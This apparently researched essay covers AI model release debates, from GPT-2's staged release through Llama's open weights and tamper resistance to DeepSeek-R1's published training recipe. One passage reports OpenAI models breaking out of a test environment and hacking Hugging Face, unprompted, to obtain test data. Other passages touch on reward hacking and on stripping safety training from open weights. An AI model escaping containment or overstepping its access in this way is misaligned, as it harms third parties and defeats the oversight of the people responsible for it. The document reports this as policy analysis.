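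In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers added that the immediate danger was small. Neither GPT-2 nor Grover could write a long article of human quality, and a propagandist would still need much human labour to keep the text on message. The largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. He thought that letting defenders query a model without seeing its weights would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research.

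His team was less open than this argument might suggest. It published the code and the smaller models, but at first shared the largest only with research teams that applied, more than 30 in all. Zellers called this vetting time-consuming and disliked that his group had made up the rules alone. He suggested that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether to release a model. Some months later, when other large models were public, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues saw "little harm" in releasing the largest Grover to everyone.

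The argument from detection is the strongest part of Zellers's case because it identifies a specific defensive benefit of sharing weights. But the 92% accuracy is well below what OpenAI thought necessary, and it depends on the defender having thousands of examples from the same generator. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* also notes the Grover team's finding that attackers can make their articles harder to catch by running them through the detector first and publishing only those that pass. Defenders can counter this by training the detector on many such articles, but publishing it still helps attackers as well as defenders.

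In September, Salesforce, a business software company, released in full a 1.6-billion-parameter model called CTRL, which it described as the largest public language model to date. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous, but he now accepted that they were and treated the danger as a reason to share them. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* argued that, as in information security research, researchers need access to tools to guard against their misuse.

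So Socher favoured openness both when he thought language models were safe and when he thought they were dangerous. The later position is coherent only if openness helps defenders more than attackers, and Salesforce's main support for this was the comparison with security. CTRL was also better suited to propaganda than GPT-2 in one respect, because users could steer it with codes, including invented web addresses. For example, a CNN-style address with a 2007 date produced a matching news report. Zellers said that propagandists needed this kind of control and that GPT-2 lacked it.

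*CTRL* (2019) describes some precautions. Experts at the Partnership on AI reviewed the release beforehand, and the team considered how people might misuse the model. The team also wrote a code of conduct and asked users to email them about how they were using the model. The team recognised that the code was not legally binding, and people planning fraud were unlikely to report their plans.

### Two students rebuild the model

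Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, wanted to show that OpenAI's delay was pointless. In *OpenGPT-2*, soon after the August release, they and their colleagues announced their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and published its weights. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to copy, and that two people with no experience in language modelling had copied one.

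The students started with Grover's published code and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. Most of Grover's settings worked without much adjustment. OpenAI had not released its dataset, but its paper explained that the pages came from links that Reddit users had rated well. The students collected such links, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most standard tests of how well a model predicts text.

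This is good evidence that $50,000 and general programming ability were enough to replicate GPT-2 by the late summer of 2019. A government or a large criminal group could easily have paid for that. The evidence is weaker that a lone fraudster could have done it, because Gokaslan and Cohen studied at a research university, had two senior co-authors and did not pay for their computers. Somebody without these advantages could have struggled. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, another replicator's account, describes confusing documentation and error messages at length.

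They worked from Grover's code as well as OpenAI's paper, and the code spared them much of the engineering. Their copy appeared about six months after the original announcement. The delay was this short partly because another team had shared its code. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, and he thought OpenAI's months of delay excessive. But a software maker uses that month to write a patch, which was not an option for GPT-2.

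The replication was meant to show that the barrier was weak, but it also removed the barrier, because anyone able to run OpenGPT-2 could now download it. The students thought this was acceptable because others could do the same work and because strong models help detect generated text.

Their dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than their model. Facebook used it to develop RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text rather than generating it, and OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa. OpenAI's own defence therefore depended in part on a public substitute for data it had withheld. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), OpenWebText was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face early that year, peaking at about 1.2 million downloads in February. Gokaslan said the dataset was important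 because OpenAI never released the original.

### New publication rules and access through a service

The dispute led to an attempt at common rules. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI began working together on publication norms in 2019, and in May 2021 the partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Its six recommendations address individual researchers, the heads of research organisations, and conferences and journals. Partnership on AI also described several ways to time a release, including waiting until protections exist, setting a date in advance, or holding work back until another group is about to publish something similar. The last option addresses the problem OpenAI faced in August 2019, but the team has to know what its rivals are doing.

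In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Writing such a statement can make researchers think about misuse, but they usually write it once the work is finished, and it does not itself limit what they publish. The Partnership on AI doubted that researchers had the training to foresee such effects. It also asked whether a public list of possible harms might give criminals ideas.

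*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed improving staged release by having a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. When the developer chooses, testers may fear losing access if they write an unflattering report. Staged release also fails if the developer can't keep the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

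OpenAI then moved away from releasing weights. In June 2020 it began to offer GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through a paid service. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation. Shevlane later called this kind of arrangement "structured access". It resembles the central access licensing that Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2018. The developer keeps control over users, which OpenAI could not do once someone had downloaded GPT-2's weights.

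A developer can offer access to a model through a service without ever publishing the weights, so this approach can protect against misuse for much longer than staged release. It also suits a company that wants to charge for its model, but it has the drawback Zellers saw in withholding weights from researchers.

### Whether the delay was worth it

OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, judging by the misuse that followed. The model did not lead to a wave of propaganda in 2019, even after equally large models became public in late summer. People later used language models for scams and fake news, but by then much better models were available. Looking back five years later, Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). He still supported OpenAI's 2019 call for governments to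 monitor AI more systematically.

The delay may still have been a reasonable decision. In February 2019 OpenAI had a model that could write convincing text about half the time, and no record of how people would use such a model. Waiting nearly nine months slightly inconvenienced outside researchers, who for part of that time could use Grover, CTRL or OpenGPT-2 instead. The delay probably prevented little harm, but it led to the first measurements of how credible the model's text was and how well it could be detected.

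Some supporters of the decision also cared less about GPT-2 than about the models that would follow. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to develop publication rules early, even if current systems don't need them. On that view, GPT-2 was a chance to practice while the stakes were low. But a false alarm also gives people a reason to dismiss the next warning.

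The capability OpenAI withheld is now common. Free chatbots write far better than GPT-2 did, and in many languages. Hobbyists can now train small models of this kind. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, described how the programmer Andrej Karpathy's software could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20.

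## Llama, 2023 to 2026: weights that cannot be recalled

In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case, much as the Grover team had done in 2019. Meta did not post the weights publicly or offer LLaMA as a public chatbot.

This arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Torrents let users download a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

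More careful vetting might not have prevented the leak. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, each with a 99.9% chance of keeping the weights private, the chance that all of them would do so would have been about 37% (0.999^1000). Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA (US Senate letter, 2023). They feared that people would use it for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Six weeks later, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The licence still restricted some uses, so the Open Source Initiative objected to the label "open source" (Entrepreneur, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s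 ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*). By July 2024, the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks, according to Fortune (2024).

### Meta's case for open weights

Zuckerberg set out his reasons that month in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Some were commercial. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had depended on Apple's, and Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. He also argued that open models would be safer.

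Zuckerberg argued that many people can examine an open model and find its faults, as they do with open-source software. He also wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model's weights fit on a small portable drive, and that most technology companies could not stop a determined thief. He thought that if all models were closed, a few large companies and hostile states would have the best ones, while universities and small firms would go without. He expected that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep malicious users in check.

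The argument that closed weights can be stolen anyway is strong for major intelligence services but much weaker for ordinary criminals. Most criminals cannot break into Meta, and a foreign spy agency has little reason to share what it steals with them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, counterfactual possession is high for a few states and low for nearly everyone else. The argument from computing power holds only if the institutions with the most computers protect the people whom criminals attack. A large bank may do this for its customers, but no such institution protects people with old routers.

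Critics in AI safety, TIME reported, warned that open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and could lead to worse.

### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five ways in which open weights differ from a closed service. More people get access to the model, and they can modify it more freely and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take the weights back, and cannot see or moderate what people do with them.

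The benefits and risks of open models come from the same properties. Running a model privately lets a hospital process patient records without sending them to another company, and it lets a fraudster work without anyone reading his requests. People who download Llama 2 also avoid the cost of training it, which Kapoor and colleagues put at about $6 million. Oversight isn't always lost completely, because many users rent an open model from a hosting company that knows which model they are running. A developer could ask such companies to watch for misuse, but it can do nothing about a copy on a private computer.

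With little skill or money, people can also remove much of the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Closed models have a similar weakness when their developers let customers train them further, but the developers can withdraw that option.

The comparison with software flaws fails most clearly here, because released weights can't be recalled. Most users want a browser patch because they are the ones at risk, but someone using an old version of Llama for fraud has no reason to install a safer one. Meta can persuade websites to stop offering the old weights, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

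### Making models resist tampering

If developers can't recall a model, they might still make it hard to modify for harmful uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how little they know about this. The technical reports on most leading open-weight models include no test of what the model can do after tampering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats such a test as necessary before release. A developer should consider all the modified versions other people might make, including the worst.

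*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an exact definition for the case in which an attacker trains the model further on data of his choice. Let L(t) be the model's expected error on those data after t training steps, and let ε be an error low enough for the attacker's purpose. The model's resistance is then

τ = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε

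A larger τ means more work for the attacker. If no amount of training brings the error down to ε, τ is infinite. τ also depends on how the attacker trains the model, so a large τ against one training method does not guarantee a large τ against another.

Data filtering is one of the more promising approaches. Developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what safety training would otherwise have to suppress. But an attacker can try to teach the model the missing material later. The October paper warns against assuming that removing information from a model necessarily makes it hard to retrain. The usual mathematical measure of how much a model's weights reveal about its data applies to the whole random process of choosing data and training, not to the particular set of weights a developer releases. A capable model may still learn the missing material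 quickly, just as a good cook who has never opened a French cookbook can quickly learn its recipes.

Filtering also looks better suited to some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses without much harm to most users. But a model's ability to find software flaws comes largely from the same understanding of programs that makes it useful to programmers.

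Researchers have had trouble comparing defences because each group used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. In October, *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an MIT Technology Review article that reported a recent finding that no current approach withstands all tampering attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that even where a model resists thousands of training steps, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

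A partial defence might still discourage a casual user. But if one skilled person removes the safeguards and posts the modified weights, nobody else needs to repeat the work, so a defence that stops 99 out of 100 attackers may protect little.

### Attacks on open models and the software around them

Openness also affects the security of the models themselves, and here Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software has some merit. Outside researchers need the weights for many kinds of safety and security research, and a company that finds a fault in its copy can try to fix it without waiting for the developer. Kapoor and colleagues also see a danger in many products depending on one model. They compare it with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put huge numbers of computers at risk because so many used similar processors. Letting people modify a model may produce more varied versions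 that do not all fail in the same way.

A programmer can read a line of code and see what it does, but no one can understand a model by reading its billions of weights. Researchers have tools for examining weights, but these find only some faults, and tracing a bias to its source may require the training data, which Meta did not release. Attackers can rehearse attacks on a private copy of the model, and they can also upload a tampered copy under a familiar name and hope that people download it by mistake.

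The software and websites people use to share models are also targets. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and used a previously unknown exploit to break into the model host Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and that nobody there knew about it for several days. The models seem to have been trying to get test data that Hugging Face stored. In October attackers targeted OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, to get the keys its users rely on to pay for other companies' AI services. In November Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, reported that intruders had accessed some customers' weights, datasets and billing details.

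InternetUA's *Три атаки на платформи ШІ* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting on all three attacks, adds that the one on Fireworks may have had nothing to do with openness. A company that hosts only closed models also stores valuable data. The attack on Hugging Face is more clearly connected to openness. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said the company has to be permissive because it wants hobbyists without institutional backing to be able to contribute. Identity checks and upload limits would make intrusion harder, but they would also exclude some of these hobbyists.

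Hugging Face has so far chosen closer monitoring, stricter network limits and much more frequent replacement of its administrative tokens, the digital keys that helped the OpenAI models get further into its systems. Solaiman warned that not every platform can afford such monitoring. In *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, Tucker (2026) quotes security professionals who expect the race to find and patch holes to go on "forever".

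The July attack supports both sides of the argument about open weights. Closed models carried it out, so keeping weights private did not prevent the harm. Hugging Face then used an open model to analyse the attack, because its questions set off the security filters of closed ones. On the other hand, Perrigo reports a common estimate that open models are three to six months behind the closed models that did this. OpenAI could stop its own models once it knew what they were doing, but a developer could not stop a downloaded model from doing the same on somebody else's computer.

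Within days, dozens of companies led by the chip maker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defending computer systems. Many of them, including Meta, had also signed a letter asking the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not.

### The marginal risk of phishing

None of this shows how much harm open weights add beyond what would happen without them. Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step method for estimating this marginal risk, a concept the US government also used in its 2024 report on open weights. The table applies the six steps to phishing emails.

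| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Phishing text |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | A small gang uses an open model to write convincing emails to company employees |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Criminals already write such emails by hand, copy old ones or use a closed chatbot |
| Existing defences | What already stops it | Spam filters, warnings in browsers and operating systems, rules for checking payments |
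| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given these risks and defences | Whether more people lose money than if the gang had only the other tools |
| Ease of new defences | How defenders could respond | Better filters, some of which may use language models themselves |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer | Whether filters keep working as the messages become more personal |

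The fourth step is easy to get wrong because the result depends on what the open model is compared with. In an invented example, a gang sends 100,000 emails a month, filters stop 99% of them, and 1% of the people who receive the rest send money, which makes 10 victims. If an open model's better writing doubles the share who pay, there are 20. If the gang had instead used a closed chatbot that wrote equally well but occasionally blocked its account, there would have been 18. The open model therefore adds 10 victims compared with using no AI, but only two compared with using the closed chatbot. Filters that stopped 99.5% of the emails would reduce the 20 victims to 10.

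Filters can often catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, for example because it links to a suspicious address. Kapoor and colleagues therefore conclude that existing defences already deal with much of the new phishing threat. Their conclusion would be less reassuring if gangs sent the emails from real accounts they had broken into, or used a model to research each victim and keep up a long conversation.

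They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Julian Hazell's 2023 study of phishing showed how language models could help criminals write personalised emails cheaply, but it did not examine existing defences or provide evidence of marginal risk. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it cannot show how much worse open models make it.

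Research on biological weapons had a similar gap. An MIT group studied what people could learn about them from language models but did not compare this with what they could find on the web. According to Stanford HAI, later studies by RAND and OpenAI made the comparison and did not find that people with a language model did significantly better. Those studies tested models much weaker than today's.

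For fake sexual images of real people, however, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk. Open image models run on a phone and let people with no photo-editing skill make such pictures of a particular person, and these pictures had already harmed victims. Assessing marginal risk can therefore produce evidence against openness as well as for it.

They thought that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software vulnerabilities. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this, and they assumed that defenders would keep having better tools. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, makes that assumption less certain. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long argued for open models, returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a wave of serious software flaws became public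 in October. He wrote that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise that month, though he also thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working".

Developers who judge each release by its marginal risk can also miss how the harm accumulates. If each of ten releases raises the harm by 5% over the one before, every developer can say that its own model adds little, but together they raise it by 63%. Kapoor and colleagues' method leaves out the benefits of openness and any danger that nobody has thought of yet, and they do not present it as a complete rule for release decisions.

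### Meta's Muse models

Meta became more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2024 essay, in which he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept its weights private. Quartz (2026) called this a departure for the company, which said it hoped to open later versions. It began doing so in August with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. Meta had made Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of the stronger Muse Spark. On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters.

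Meta did not open its best model. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it introduced Muse Wonder and a fuller version of it as its most capable models and offered Muse Wonder to developers through its own service. Muse Spark Open is less capable than Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), and it came out six months after the closed Muse Spark. This was close to a staged release, since the public got weights only after Meta had some experience with a similar model.

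Zuckerberg's stated reasons for opening weights again were mostly about power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. This continues part of his 2024 case. Commercial and political motives probably mattered too. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness would give it an argument for public and government support. Zuckerberg also defended distillation, although the US government wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, quotes him as saying that people should be free to learn from "anything you can observe".

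The new releases come with more safeguards than the first LLaMA did. Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that the model met the company's thresholds for the most severe risks. Meta's announcement does not cover how well this training holds up after someone modifies the model.

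## DeepSeek-R1, 2025: a published training recipe and the pace of progress

Llama's weights gave more people a capability that Meta already had. A published method can also help other laboratories build the next, stronger model sooner, and DeepSeek-R1 is a good case for studying how much sooner. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 with a paper explaining how it was trained. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released a similar model, o1, but kept most of its method secret.

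### What OpenAI kept secret about o1

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are both reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer and can correct themselves along the way. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also published graphs showing that o1 did better at hard mathematics after more of this training, and when it had more time to work out an answer.

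OpenAI did not publish o1's algorithm, practice problems, size or weights. It also showed customers only a summary of the model's intermediate steps. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage, since rivals could have trained their own models on the full steps.

Such secrecy had become normal at the leading laboratories. In 2017, Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that most leading developers were highly, though not completely, open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, design, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

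Still, rivals learned from o1's release that reasoning models worked, that reinforcement learning was the way to train them, and that longer thinking helped.

### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, under a licence that let anyone use the model commercially and train other models on its outputs. It did not release its training data or training code. The January paper described the method but left out many settings, which DeepSeek added in an expanded version later that year. The details below come from that version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

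The team began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then gave the model math and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. A program compared the model's final answers to the math problems with the known answers, and ran its code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model earned a further reward for laying out its reasoning in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

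The 26,000 mathematics questions included no proofs, because a program could not easily check them. The team also avoided using a second AI model to grade reasoning problems. In long training runs, a model tends to find incorrect answers that such a grader accepts, a problem known as reward hacking.

DeepSeek turned these rewards into training signals with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 and gives four answers, of which only the first is right.

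| Sampled answer | Reward | Difference from the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 190 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 420 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary, is 0.433. Each answer's score is

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write the steps that led to 210 and less likely to write the other three answers. The method limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy.

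If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have scored only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. So a rare success on a hard question counts for more than a routine success on an easy one. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The recipe therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems occasionally.

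An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model of similar size to predict how good an answer is. GRPO does without the second model, which saves memory and computing power. But in DeepSeek's comparison, carefully tuned PPO performed almost as well as GRPO. Publishing GRPO therefore saved other developers money and effort, but a rich laboratory could probably have managed without it. DeepSeek had already published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1.

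In the full run, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, that came to about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and rechecked its work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

The result, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the team first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. The team then had this model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. After training on these and a final round of reinforcement learning, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, little more than R1-Zero, but the extra stages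 mostly made it a better general assistant.

DeepSeek later reported that the computing for R1's additional training cost about $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model. These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated. It estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

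The release of R1's weights mattered more for security than the publication of its training recipe. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that users might trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, and that the model's better reasoning could make those instructions more workable.

### The replications

Other researchers began testing the recipe within days. Early projects included TinyZero and DeepScaleR, both from the University of California, Berkeley, and DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

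| Date in 2025 | Project | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | TinyZero | Under $30 | A model with 3 billion parameters learned to check its own work in a number puzzle |
| February | DeepScaleR | About $4,500 | A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from about 29% to 43% on the AIME |
| March | DAPO | Not disclosed | A model with 32 billion parameters reached 50% on the AIME |

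TinyZero and DeepScaleR were cheap partly because they started from models that others had already paid to train. TinyZero also tested the idea on only one kind of puzzle, a much narrower task than building a general reasoning model. DeepScaleR started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, so it shows the value of shared weights as well as the shared recipe.

DAPO is the most informative of the three. DeepSeek had reported 47% on the AIME after applying its method to the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, but the DAPO team got only 30% when it first tried standard GRPO. The team had to make several improvements to beat DeepSeek's score, and then published them with its code and data. DeepSeek's January paper thus gave a skilled team a starting point, but not enough information to reproduce the result directly.

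Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese laboratories began building large general models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to get close to the best open models. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and also published a paper on a similar form of reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek had kept its recipe secret, other developers would still have had Moonshot's within days. But Moonshot kept k1.5's weights private, so R1's weights would have been harder to replace than its recipe.

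### Testing Bostrom's predictions

Bostrom examined how openness affects the pace and safety of AI development. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He expected it to spread existing techniques faster in the short term, because sharing software or an idea with one more person costs almost nothing. He thought the effect would be small, since so much was already public. The quick replications of R1 fit his prediction of faster spread. His prediction of a small effect fits less well, because by 2025 the leading laboratories published much less and each new recipe mattered more.

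Bostrom was less sure about the medium term. If competitors can copy every discovery, a company earns less from its research and may do less of it. This applies mainly when a general rule or norm makes all developers more open. When a single laboratory decides to publish more, its rivals can still profit from their own secrets, and he thought such decisions would probably speed up progress. Open research also benefits companies by keeping their skills current, giving them a head start while others copy them, and attracting researchers who want to publish.

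Open models have put pressure on prices. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That ranking overstates their share of the market because, as Epoch AI notes, most of Claude's users probably don't go through OpenRouter. Investment has not fallen. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the American data-centre boom as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

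Much of this money pays for computers, which rivals can't copy from a published paper. Bostrom had predicted that computing power would matter more once everyone had the same algorithms. The investment boom makes a general collapse in investment look unlikely, but it doesn't refute his worry about research incentives, because companies might still be spending less on discoveries that rivals can copy.

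Bostrom's main long-term concern was that openness could tighten the race to build very advanced AI. A laboratory that needs six months to make a new system safe can pause to do the work if its closest competitor is a year behind. If the competitor is only three months behind, pausing means losing the lead, possibly to someone less careful. A narrow lead also discourages safety measures that make a model slower or less capable. Bostrom also thought that more openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research, because safety research tends to be public already.

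Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. An American leader with a seven-month lead could take Bostrom's six months and still be a month ahead of its Chinese competitors, but with a four-month lead it would end up two months behind.

But a leading laboratory's closest competitor is often another closed laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. If OpenAI had paused for six months, it would have had to worry about Anthropic first. Open publication may make the race even closer, but ending open publication would not have given either company a comfortable lead.

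Bostrom also saw benefits in a tighter race, which makes one company or small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Zuckerberg later made a similar argument for open weights.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimating how much publication speeds up AI requires knowing roughly how fast the methods improve. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the computing power needed to train a model to the same level falls each year. If methods improve threefold in a year, a training run that needed 3,000 chips for a month would need only 1,000 a year later.

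The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three times a year by tracking the falling price of using open models with a given level of performance, then removing the part of the fall due to cheaper hardware. This estimate includes gains in the efficiency of running models as well as improvements in training, so the two studies do not measure exactly the same quantity.

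Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computing power and found that the power needed fell by a factor of two to 400 a year, with a median of about ten. It calls this method "quite unreliable" because there were few models to compare. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, measures how quickly later models reach a level that some model has already reached, so its estimate may include gains from training on a stronger model's outputs.

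Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews this work and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table shows what that range means for a training run that costs $10 million today, if hardware prices stay the same.

| Improvement per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
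| 2 times | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 times | $3.3 million | $1.1 million |
| 10 times | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 50 times | $200,000 | $4,000 |

If the top of the range is right, a hobbyist could soon afford training that only a company can pay for today, and withholding weights would protect a capability only briefly. If the bottom is right, the cost would still exclude most individuals and small groups for years. The evidence doesn't settle which end is closer to the truth.

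Recent work also casts doubt on whether the gains are available to everyone. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the improvements in a small modern model one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together these improvements explained less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

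Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to changes that help more when the model is larger. They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) of computing power to match what the old one did with C. If f(C) is 5 for a small training run and 500 for a huge one, a single "rate of progress" is misleading.

The main example is the Transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. In the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The other important change came from a 2022 DeepMind finding, known as Chinchilla, about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. By extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic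 scale, to these two changes.

That extrapolation is bold because, as Epoch AI points out, it runs from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. If it is roughly right, though, developers with a lot of computing power gained far more from these published methods than anyone with a few chips did. This supports the view that sharing an algorithm mainly affects the leading developers.

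Algorithms may not be the main cause of these efficiency gains. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's training about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs are fairly similar, and Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of the improvement. Companies publish far less about their data than about their model designs, so open papers contributed less to this part of the progress.

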